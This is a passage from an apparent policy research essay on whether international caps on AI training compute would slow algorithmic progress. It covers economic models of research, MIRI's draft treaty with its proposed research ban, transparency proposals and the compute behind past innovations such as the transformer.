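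In the larger model, both methods finished with a lower loss than the baseline after the same number of training steps. By the paper's definition, that should give a gain above 1, but the paper reports gains below 1. The combined gain from the supposedly scale-independent methods fell from about 3.5 in the smaller model to 1.8 in the larger. Two model sizes and partly completed training runs are too little to establish a trend in either direction.

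### Extrapolation from tiny models

The MIT experiments covered more sizes but were smaller still. With 40 tokens per parameter, their largest transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. The estimate for 2023 therefore extends the fitted lines across a more than 50,000-fold increase in compute, and small errors matter over that range. If the LSTM's true exponent were 0.072 instead of 0.067, a 100,000-fold increase in compute would widen the transformer's lead about 13-fold, compared with 25-fold on the published figures. When Gundlach's team varied their assumptions, the estimated total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, but the two scale-dependent changes always accounted for most of it.

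A better LSTM would also reduce the gap. The team used a plain single-layer design and left out variants developed after the transformer. Using one layer was reasonable, since it did better than two at both the smallest and largest sizes tested. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. The paper acknowledges that more careful tuning could narrow the gap or even change the exponents.

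The result seems to be decent evidence that the gain grows with compute, but not good evidence that it reaches 352 at 2023 levels. The transformer's lead more than tripled within the range the team tested, and Sanderson's estimate from the translation results falls between the tested values and the extrapolation.

### Data and reinforcement learning

All these estimates concern pre-training loss, which is convenient to measure but is not the measure that matters for a treaty. It is a poor measure of gains from better data, because a model's loss depends on the text used to test it. Gundlach's team put the gain from data at a factor of up to 3 but considered the figure too uncertain to include in their totals.

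Data may have mattered much more than that for useful abilities, even in small models. Byrnes compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold drop might come from a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for better use of the hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms and 8 for better data. Algorithms and data together would then account for a factor of 40, or about 1.7× a year over seven years.

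The breakdown is a guess, and nanochat trains on educational text that suits those tests. Still, all of this progress came after the transformer, at a scale that most caps would allow. If a cap declined at the 17% a year suggested by the loss experiments, capability could rise quite quickly. Some data methods may even work best under a cap. Forethought cites a study in which filtering out poor text improved a model at low compute but made it worse when compute was plentiful.

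The largest gap in the evidence concerns reinforcement learning. The MIT paper cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but nobody has measured how that gain changes with scale. There is reason to expect it to grow, because training can reward only the successes that a model sometimes achieves, which are few in a weak model, and because small models stop improving sooner than large ones. Forethought thinks strong scale dependence is likely but has found no conclusive evidence. A clean experiment would be difficult because reinforcement learning follows several other stages of training that affect its results.

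How long a compute cap would restrict reinforcement learning could depend on why it works badly on small models. If it needs a model that is already capable, better data and pre-training could eventually produce one within the cap. If it needs a large amount of compute regardless of how capable the model is, the cap would restrict it for much longer.

### Smaller gains and undiscovered ideas

A cap could make a new method less valuable or stop researchers from finding it, and the evidence is much better for the first effect. Researchers confined to tiny models could still have noticed the transformer, because its efficiency gain was 7.9 even at the weaker performance level in the MIT experiments. The commenter who replied to Josephson points out that the original work on the transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention used final training runs of only about 10¹⁹ FLOP,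 around seven orders of magnitude below the largest runs. The commenter argues that researchers can use small experiments to find methods whose gains grow with scale, if the growth is predictable.

The Chinchilla rule is a better example of an idea that a cap might have delayed. Byrnes suggests that Kaplan's mistake survived until 2022 partly because it mattered little before training runs became huge, and partly because exposing it took many expensive runs. Under a strict cap, researchers might have kept making the mistake for years. But it would have done them little harm, since the Kaplan and Chinchilla recommendations differ much less at small scale.

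Gundlach's team suggest that some methods may make small models worse but large models better. Researchers under a cap would probably discard these after the first test. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, because the historical record contains only those that someone tried at a larger scale. Forethought adds that larger runs make good ideas easier to recognise. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, whereas a gain of a few per cent in a small model is easy to confuse with better tuning.

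Ideas that researchers have found but can't fully exploit under the cap create a different problem for a treaty. While the cap holds, these ideas bring only a small efficiency gain, so regulators need to lower the cap only slightly to offset it. If the agreement collapses, or one state secretly carries out a much larger training run, the developer gets the larger gain immediately. Regulators who judged the ideas only by their results under the cap would underestimate what such a run could produce.

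## The view that a cap slows research by a measurable fraction

Economists who study AI research treat the effect of a cap as a matter of degree. They model research as production, with labour and experiments as inputs and better methods as the output, and estimate how much the output falls when experiments become scarce. Most of this work was originally about whether AI systems that do research could keep improving themselves without more chips. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calls a shortage of compute the best objection to the idea that they could. The same equations apply if a treaty causes the shortage.

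### Progress from labour and compute

The simplest equation is the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists have long used to describe how factories combine workers and machines:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ Lᵃ × Kᵇ

Here L is research labour, K is experiment compute, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponents a and b show how strongly progress responds to each input. If b is 0.45, a 1% cut in compute slows progress by about 0.45%. If b were 0, compute would make no difference, and if it were 1, progress would fall in proportion to compute. People who expect efficiency research to continue on small computers in effect believe b is low. The two exponents usually add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress.

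Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, suggests exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about how much AI tools speed up a company's work. With those exponents and the same staff, progress would be about 2.1 times slower (5^0.45) with a fifth of the compute and 2.8 times slower with a tenth. If methods had been improving 3× a year, they would now improve about 1.7× a year in the first case and 1.5× in the second.

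These exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt says the one for compute might be 0.3 or 0.7. At those values, a tenfold cut in compute would slow progress by a factor of 2 or 5, respectively. Greenblatt also trusts the formula only for changes of less than about 30-fold.

Labour in this version means how fast the existing staff work, not how many there are. To offset a tenfold cut in compute, everyone would have to work about 6.6 times faster. Hiring 6.6 times as many people would help much less, since many research steps have to wait for earlier ones.

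Greenblatt estimates that better methods account for about two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest. So a cap that stopped training runs from growing and also cut experiment compute tenfold would reduce overall progress to roughly 24% of its present pace. A regulator deciding how fast to lower the cap needs to know only how much progress in methods would slow.

All these slowdowns assume that the cap reduces K. Cunningham and colleagues model K separately from the compute that companies use for training and for running AI systems that help with research. A research-compute cap or a strict hardware cap would reduce K, but a per-run cap might not.

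### What researchers say about having less compute

Forecasters have arrived at similar numbers by interviewing and surveying researchers. The AI Futures Project, which models the path to advanced AI, assumes that ten times more experiment compute gives about 2.5 times more research effort, an exponent of 0.4. The group warns in the post introducing its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that only some of the model's values rest on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

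This kind of evidence can be thin. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), an earlier forecast by two of the group's members, drew on two informal polls. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median respondent expected ten times more compute to speed up their research by a factor of between 1.2 and 2. Six AI safety researchers answered a similar poll on Slack. Their median answers were that ten times more compute would make them 1.18 times faster and that a tenth of their compute would leave them at 60% of their current speed. Answers to the second question ranged from 20% to 100%.

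Kokotajlo and Lifland then lowered the 60% to 40%, because researchers at leading AI companies depend more on compute than the people polled do. The adjustment is sensible, but it means the size of the slowdown, a factor of 2.5, comes as much from their judgement as from the polls. Greenblatt's similar exponent isn't independent confirmation, because Redwood Research describes the formula as basically a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model.

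The Slack answers are also lopsided. A tenfold increase in compute speeds up the respondents by only 18%, while a tenfold decrease makes them 1.7 times slower. A Cobb-Douglas function would give the same factor in both directions. Six people can't establish much, but the pattern is plausible. A team with enough chips may lack the people to use more, while a team that loses most of its chips has people waiting for results. If the pattern holds, estimates of what researchers would gain from extra compute will understate what they would lose under a cap.

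In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, five researchers from leading AI companies also expected experiment compute to be a bottleneck. Their direct experience makes them better placed to judge than most poll respondents, but five is a small sample.

### Whether labour can replace compute

The Cobb-Douglas function assumes a particular answer to the question of how easily one input can replace the other. A more general function leaves that open:

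research effort = (b × Kˢ + a × Lˢ)^(1/s), where s = 1 − 1/σ

K and L are now measured relative to their present levels, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and extra labour can readily make up for missing compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, like trucks and drivers, and more of one is of little use without more of the other. When σ is exactly 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. This is called the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function because σ stays the same as the inputs change.

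With Greenblatt's 0.55 and 0.45 and no change in labour, the slowdown depends on σ as follows:

| σ | Fivefold cut in compute | Tenfold cut | Hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8× | 2.1× | 2.8× |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.1× | 2.8× | 7.9× |
| 0.5 | 2.8× | 5.1× | 46× |
| Close to 0 | 5× | 10× | 100× |

The choice of σ hardly matters for a fivefold cut, since the rows for 2, 1 and 0.5 are close, but it matters more than anything else for a hundredfold cut. The value of σ also determines whether a larger workforce, human or AI, could restore the old pace. If σ is 1 or more, enough labour can always do so. If σ is 0.5, progress after a tenfold cut in compute would reach only 22% of its old pace even with unlimited labour.

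More labour can save compute in practical ways. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that companies often leave medium-sized experiments running unattended overnight. With more engineers, they could check each experiment for bugs beforehand and stop it as soon as the result was clear. Researchers could also put more thought into which experiments to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as their company's best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, with no extra compute. The respondents were friends of the forecasters and were estimating something nobody has tried, but their answers suggest that the same chips could run much more informative experiments.

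Researchers eventually have to run experiments to test their ideas. Better planning can eliminate wasted runs, but each saving is available only once, so a team that has already eliminated most of its waste will find the next tenfold cut in compute harder to absorb. This is a reason to doubt high values of σ for deep cuts. With σ at 2, the formula implies that research would continue at 30% of its normal pace with no experiment compute at all, which is hard to believe in a field that depends so heavily on experiments.

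### An attempt to measure substitution

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from company data. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from PitchBook, a business database, and the price of compute from chip rental rates. They took wages from financial statements where they could, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites.

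The method estimates σ from how companies respond to prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will shift toward whichever input has become cheaper, and a larger shift implies a higher σ. Over the period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and compute per employee rose by even more than relative prices changed. That gives a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

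Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate with a different measure of compute. They counted near-frontier experiments, defined as research compute divided by training compute, instead of raw operations, because an experiment needs more compute to show what will work in leading models as those models grow. The cost of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, yet companies have spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as they would if labour could not replace it. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would make labour and experiments almost perfect complements.

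The two versions therefore give opposite answers from the same data. Whitfill and Wu consider the data for the raw-compute version somewhat better. But they also note that accounting for the size of training runs reversed the result, which should not have happened if that version were right.

Their checks mostly preserve the contrast, with one important exception. When they calculated compute prices differently, the raw-compute estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.1. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 2.58 indicates substitutes and 0.89 indicates complements. The lower estimate is also close enough to 1 that Cobb-Douglas would fit too.

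The weakest part of the data is research compute, which no company reports regularly. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year, so the estimate near zero comes entirely from changes in staff numbers. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed. In a later paper, Whitfill and two co-authors assume that experiments use nine times as much compute as training, rather than a third as much. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but there is little reason to think it did.

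Even if the estimate near zero were right, some caps would not slow research much. In the near-frontier version, progress depends on research compute relative to training compute. If a cap reduced both tenfold, the frontier would move down to smaller models, so developers could run as many near-frontier experiments as before and the equation gives no slowdown. A per-run cap alone would make such experiments more plentiful. A research-compute cap that left training runs at their present size would make them scarcer, and progress would fall almost in proportion to the cut. The raw-compute version does not distinguish between these caps, so the disagreement is partly about which kind of cap would work.

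### Halting the growth of compute

A cap may also simply stop compute from growing, and the formulas above give no immediate slowdown in that case, because neither input has fallen. Any slowdown comes from ideas getting harder to find. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, include this effect in a model of how algorithmic efficiency, A, grows with experiment compute, E:

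dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which A rises. β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find as A increases, and λ measures the return to additional experiments. As long as E grows exponentially, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Keeping efficiency improving at a steady pace therefore requires more experiments each year.

The paper applies this to the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a person would take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while OpenAI's compute for research and training also grew at a steady rate. From these two trends and the equation above, Whitfill and colleagues derive that the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional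 to that of compute. If the growth rate of compute halved, the time horizon would double every fourteen months instead of every seven.

This result depends on the assumption that experiment compute is the only input to research. The equation does not include labour, so nothing can make up for slower growth in compute. The paper acknowledges this and adds that the assumption rules out AI systems accelerating progress by doing research. It also assumes that compute for experiments and compute for training grow together, but a per-run cap would change that.

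An appendix adds human researchers, using a Cobb-Douglas function and staff growth of 1.6× a year. Halving compute growth then reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The exponents come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, but appear to be switched. The appendix uses 0.67 for labour, whereas Ho and Whitfill use it for compute, and Ho and Whitfill's other figures are consistent only with their version. Correcting this would bring the result closer to 50%. The result is close to 50% either way, partly because slower growth in training compute reduces the time horizon directly, whatever happens to research.

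A complete halt to growth is more relevant to a cap than a halving. Suppose that λ is 1 and β is 1.05, which roughly matches the ratio of 0.95 that the appendix uses, and that efficiency is improving 3× a year when experiment compute stops growing. Under the equation, the pace falls to about 1.7× a year after one year, 1.4× after two and 1.2× after five. Research slows substantially even though everyone keeps their existing chips, but regulators would see little change in the first months. If the equation included growing labour, the pace would level off instead of falling toward zero.

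Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers trained models of several sizes with nearly the same methods, so differences between them mostly reflect training compute. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon rose with compute in a fairly straight line, as the model requires, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. This is useful evidence about how training compute affects the time horizon, but it doesn't test whether research needs experiment compute, which is the assumption that matters here.

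The paper's forecasts concern an ordinary slowdown in investment, without a treaty. If OpenAI's compute follows the company's own projections, which slow after about 2028, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Epoch AI also expects compute growth to slow, because each tenfold increase adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. It estimates that a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as current trends suggest. A slowdown of this kind would mean fewer or smaller experiments even without a cap. Using the historical rate of algorithmic progress as a baseline may therefore overstate the additional effect of a cap.

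### Cuts beyond the range of the data

Labour and compute have risen together, which is a problem for all of these estimates that more years of similar data wouldn't solve. By Ho and Whitfill's figures, compute has grown about 3.7-fold a year, research labour 2.3-fold and efficiency 3-fold. With an exponent of 0.67 for compute and 0.33 for labour, the combined research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. With the exponents reversed, it grew 2.7-fold. Either rate is compatible with a 3-fold rise in efficiency, given a small change in how quickly ideas are assumed to get harder to find. But a tenfold cut in compute would slow research 4.7-fold with the first set of exponents and 2.1-fold with the second.

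The companies in the data also chose their own inputs. A company with promising ideas can raise money for both staff and chips, so compute and progress would rise together even if compute contributed little to progress. Whitfill and Wu tried to reduce this problem by predicting what each company paid from local wage levels, which AI companies have little influence over. Their results barely changed, but this is weak reassurance with only four companies, and the method doesn't address the missing data on research compute.

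A strict cap would take developers well outside the conditions that these numbers describe. Greenblatt's 30-fold limit would cover a moderate reduction in experiment compute but not a hundredfold one, for which the plausible slowdowns in the table range from less than 3 times to more than 40. The estimates are more useful for five- to tenfold cuts, where most of the estimated slowdowns are between 2 and 5 times. They share assumptions and rest heavily on judgement, but they fit poorly with either no effect or a complete halt.

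Ho and Whitfill propose a more direct test, in which a company would randomly assign compute budgets to its researchers and compare what they discover. At least for moderate cuts, this would separate the effect of compute from that of labour, which can't be done with past data. But a trial of a few months would miss any lasting shift toward research that needs less compute. AI Futures Project also leaves that shift out of its model, but acknowledges that it could speed up progress.

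## The view that research itself must also be restricted

Even if a cap slowed research, some progress would continue. Suppose methods improved by 1.5× a year, roughly the rate suggested above for a tenfold cut in experiment compute. After ten years under a fixed cap, developers could build systems that would now take about 58 times as much compute as the cap allows. Some supporters of a cap therefore want governments to restrict research as well.

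MIRI's draft treaty is the most detailed proposal of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop general AI capabilities from advancing, possibly for decades. The coalition would aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every cognitive task, until developers know how to build it safely. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. This limit would rule out a repeat of DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

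Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running efficiently at low numerical precision could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

### What the draft bans and whom it monitors

The research ban covers training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the compute limits. It also covers better designs for AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work. The list is long because a company might otherwise split a project between countries, for instance by hiring someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

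Research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities. An international office would decide which research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring, and could revise those decisions as the field changed.

Each country would have an agency to keep in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment, and place auditors in organisations such as former AI companies. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A broader definition would cover many more people, such as the roughly 70,000 who attend the top AI conferences or the millions or tens of millions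 who know the basics.

Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only known methods, since a new method would be evidence of illegal research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to verify a ban and rates this check among the most valuable. A group that found a better method in a small hidden data centre would want to use it in a large one, where inspectors would be watching.

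### Why MIRI accepts a ban

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They accept it anyway because they see three ways continued research could defeat a limit on training.

The first is steady algorithmic progress, which reduces the size of the chip clusters that inspectors have to find. If progress continued at 3× a year, the limit would fall from 16 H100s to less than one within three years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could then monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

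Sudden jumps in algorithmic progress are a separate danger. The transformer alone brought gains equal to nearly two years of average progress, and another invention of that size could arrive with little warning. Finally, all current leading models are built with deep learning, which uses large neural networks. A different approach might need so much less compute that limits on training runs would barely affect it.

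The argument from steady progress depends on how fast methods would improve under the cap. At the 1.9× a year that Forethought derived for training runs held at constant size, the cluster limit would take a little over four years to fall to one H100. At 17% a year, the rate that remained after excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, it would take almost 18 years. Because of slower rates like these, Forethought thinks a hard cap depends less on a research ban.

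This answers the first argument well but not the other two. The 17% figure leaves out the kind of jump that worries MIRI and most of the gain from better data. The 1.9× figure assumes runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's limit, and the rate could differ at larger scale.

Another Forethought paper gives scale less weight. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that the size of the effect depends on how people measure progress. A company that compares its newest methods with those from a few months earlier will barely inflate its estimate, because compute has not grown much in that time. Davidson guesses that companies do measure progress this way, and asks them to publish the data. But MIRI's 3× figure comes from a comparison across more than a decade, so growing compute could have inflated it much more.

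### How much a ban would slow research

No one has measured how far a worldwide ban would reduce AI research. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because penalties might include prison, investors would withdraw, and most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. If effort includes both labour and compute, and progress falls in proportion to it, progress of 3× a year would slow to a gain of between 1% and 12% a year. That is far slower than the 1.5× a year (a 50% gain) suggested above for a large cut in compute alone.

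Scher describes the guess as speculative and sensitive to how credible the enforcement is. The guess also treats all research effort alike, although the people who continued their research would not be a random sample. Some would be academics with a few chips, but others might work for a well-funded government with good security.

Barnett describes several ways a ban could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to let foreign officials interview them. States that keep inspectors out of military data centres would probably also keep them out of classified research programmes. Their rivals would then suspect a secret programme even if none existed, and might start their own. But Barnett also points out that few people can advance the field, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them without anyone noticing.

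AI systems that can do research would remove much of that advantage. A secret project now needs both experts and chips, but with capable enough AI it would need only chips. For this reason, Scher considers undeclared data centres the hardest problem. About half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier catalogue needed less computing power than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

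A failed ban would also have lasting consequences. Barnett judges that if research restrictions broke down, states would find it difficult to restore them and almost impossible to reverse the algorithmic progress made in the meantime. Researchers would still know the new methods even if governments locked up the chips again.

### Letting compute grow while slowing research

The AI Futures Project proposes that governments hold back algorithmic progress, so that most improvement comes from larger training runs. This is nearly the reverse of a compute cap. In *AI 2040*, a scenario and set of recommendations published in July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues imagine that the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Forethought reports that the largest training runs in this plan grow from 10²⁶ FLOP today to 10³² in 2035, or about 4.6× a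 year, which is close to the recent pace.

The plan favours growth in compute because inspectors can see data centres, whereas a new method is information that can spread anywhere. A secret project could copy a better algorithm within days of learning about it, but copying a giant data centre would take years and a great deal of electricity. Some critics would rather restrict the supply of compute and rely on scarcity to slow research.

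Forethought's argument about scale counts against this plan. If larger training runs make good ideas easier to find, governments would be encouraging the same discoveries they were trying to suppress. Delay could also make a discovery more disruptive. In Forethought's example, a method that would give a 3× gain today might give 100× if researchers found it later, with much more compute.

The plan partly allows for this. Governments would steer companies toward improvements that don't spread easily, including methods that work only with large amounts of compute. A secret project with few chips would gain little from such a method even if it obtained a full description. These methods are therefore less dangerous if they leak, although they become harder to suppress as compute grows.

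*Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* acknowledges that progress in methods is hard to regulate, and says that it is harder to limit with cap-and-trade, in which companies buy and sell a fixed supply of permits. Such a scheme needs a unit that inspectors can count, such as chips or FLOP, and ideas have no comparable unit.

### Publication as a separate lever

MIRI's draft would forbid publishing prohibited methods, while *AI 2040* would require companies to publish almost everything. Both predict that their rule would slow progress. A publication ban would make laboratories repeat one another's experiments and would keep outsiders from building on their methods.

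*AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, proposes that anyone should be able to see the code and experiments of leading AI projects almost immediately. Companies would keep secret only the finished models, some of their training data and a few other details. The supplement argues that secret methods are a company's main advantage over its rivals, so companies would have much less reason to fund research if they had to share each discovery at once.

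The incentive effect is plausible but untested, and there is some historical reason to doubt it. Google published the transformer, and AI researchers published much of the work that led to it. A company might also profit from being first to use a method, even if its rivals could read about it the same day. And secret projects could immediately use any new discovery without publishing anything in return.

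Full openness would be a large change. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, recently examined the risk that leading companies could lose control of their models. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), a METR employee writes that the evaluators had to tie each question to a specific risk and couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and companies could remove whatever they chose from the published report. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss everything the companies had disclosed.

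Despite this secrecy, major advances spread quickly. Researchers change jobs and talk to one another, and knowing that something is possible encourages others to try it. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other companies produced similar models within months, in some cases with several times less training compute.

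These examples suggest that secrecy delays the copying of a major advance by months rather than years. But both products were famous, and rivals knew from the products' success what to look for. A trick that only makes training cheaper might stay secret much longer, and researchers who study leaks can't count secrets that never leaked.

The *Transparency Plan* gives rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak under different rules. With full openness, about 67% would leak rather than all of it, because some progress consists of large datasets that would stay inside the data centres. If researchers worked inside a secure site but could go home, about 47% would leak, because people can memorise many algorithms. If they could not leave the site or send messages out, the guess is that 14% would still leak. Its authors say they are not security experts and would welcome better estimates.

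A secrecy rule is also weaker than a ban on research, because a large company or government programme could keep making its own discoveries. Scher expects protecting today's methods to set secret projects back at first, perhaps leaving them several months behind the leading companies. Secrecy would give no assurance that they weren't advancing after that.

### What earlier restrictions did

Governments have restricted research before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret in the United States from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has no connection to the government. American officials treated encryption as a weapon in export controls until 1996, and they can still forbid inventors to disclose or use a patented idea that affects national security. Biologists also restricted their own research at the Asilomar conference in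 1975, where they agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scher and colleagues cite all of these as precedents but do not estimate how much any of them slowed research.

Economists have measured the effect of a much milder restriction. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) used publication and citation data to compare changes in American stem cell research after the decision with changes in comparable research. They estimated that American output fell 35% to 40% below what they would otherwise have expected.

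Most of that shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and American research partly recovered afterward. Scientists at elite universities and those who worked with foreign partners led the recovery. If progress in AI methods slowed by a similar amount, a rate of 3× a year would drop to about 2×, assuming that progress falls in proportion to the number of papers.

The comparison with AI is loose. A worldwide criminal ban would be much stricter than a limit on one source of funding in one country, and it would leave researchers fewer foreign partners. On the other hand, leading AI companies don't depend on federal grants. The result should still worry supporters of a ban, because the best-connected scientists recovered first by finding a way around the rule, and their counterparts in AI are the people a treaty would most need to stop.

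### Drawing the line

A ban also requires officials to judge what an idea will lead to. Google's researchers introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper about translation, and MIRI's exemption for specific applications could have covered that work. An official reading the paper then would have needed unusual foresight to prohibit it. Scher proposes that researchers in sensitive areas register their plans in advance and submit results for review before publication, but concedes that predicting the effects of research is inherently difficult.

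A ban on algorithmic research could also block some safety research. The *Transparency Plan* mentions a hypothetical architecture that learns from less data and is easier for people to understand. A strict ban would forbid it because it saves compute, even though it might make AI safer. MIRI's draft would give safety researchers more time, but they would have to work without new methods of this kind or larger models to study.

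Enforcement would also intrude on scientific freedom. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, secure offices without personal phones, sting operations and lie detectors. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. American courts might also reject some of the restrictions. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy violated freedom of speech. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but think an unrestricted race to superintelligence creates more.

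Some newer proposals would limit the compute available for research, to avoid having to judge ideas. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies might have to devote 70% of their compute to serving customers and 25% to safety research, leaving about 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions, which would make that share poorly suited to developing a secret advantage. Auditors therefore wouldn't have to decide whether a project was really about safety.

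Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap compute for capabilities research at 15% of a company's total. Their example company uses 64% for such research before the cap, so the cap would cut it a little more than fourfold. With an exponent of 0.45 for compute, that would slow progress in methods by a factor of about 1.9. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the start of rapid AI self-improvement by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to prepare a more durable arrangement, such as *AI 2040* or MIRI's agreement.

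## Who invented past efficiency gains, and with how much compute

How much compute an inventor needs depends on what one counts. The experiments in the first paper on an idea may take very little. The inventors' employer may own thousands of times more, so failed attempts that nobody reported could have used far more than the published experiments. One might also count a test in a large model, since other developers may not accept that the idea matters until somebody has run one.

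The table lists these amounts separately for eight innovations, in FLOP. Most figures for first papers come from Barnett's catalogue. Where a developer published only the sizes of a model and its training text, the figure comes from the training compute formula given at the start, counting only active parameters.

| Innovation | Inventors | Used in the first work | Available to the inventors | Needed to show that it mattered |
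|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Google | 4 × 10¹⁹ | Over 10²¹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹, for translation |
| Mixture-of-experts for language (2017) | Google | At least 1.4 × 10²⁰ | Over 10²¹ | 10²² to 10²³ |
| Rotary position embeddings (2021) | A Chinese company | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | Unknown | Under 10²⁰ |
| FlashAttention (2022) | University-led American team | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | Unknown | 6.2 × 10²⁰ or less |
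| Chinchilla rule (2022) | DeepMind | 1.05 × 10²³ | At least 7 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Muon (2024) | Keller Jordan and six collaborators | About 10²⁰ for the largest listed run | Mostly one collaborator's chips | About 10²³ |
| QK-Clip (2025) | Moonshot AI | Unpublished | At least 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning (2024) | OpenAI | Unpublished | Unpublished | 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, including its base model |

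### Invented and proven in small runs

Google researchers designed the transformer for translation. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing attention alone instead of networks that read text in sequence, Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin with building the first models, and Niki Parmar with testing "countless model variants". The smaller version trained in 12 hours and the larger one in three and a half days, both on one machine with eight P100 chips.

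The larger version took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. At translating English into French, it beat a combination of several of Google's earlier models that had taken 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 48 times as much. A run of that size was enough to show that the new design translated better. The later and much broader claim, that it could also become the basis of a general-purpose chatbot, took far more compute to demonstrate.

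Even the follow-up work used little compute. *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018), which tested different settings for English-to-Czech translation, took about four years of GPU time, or six months on eight GPUs.

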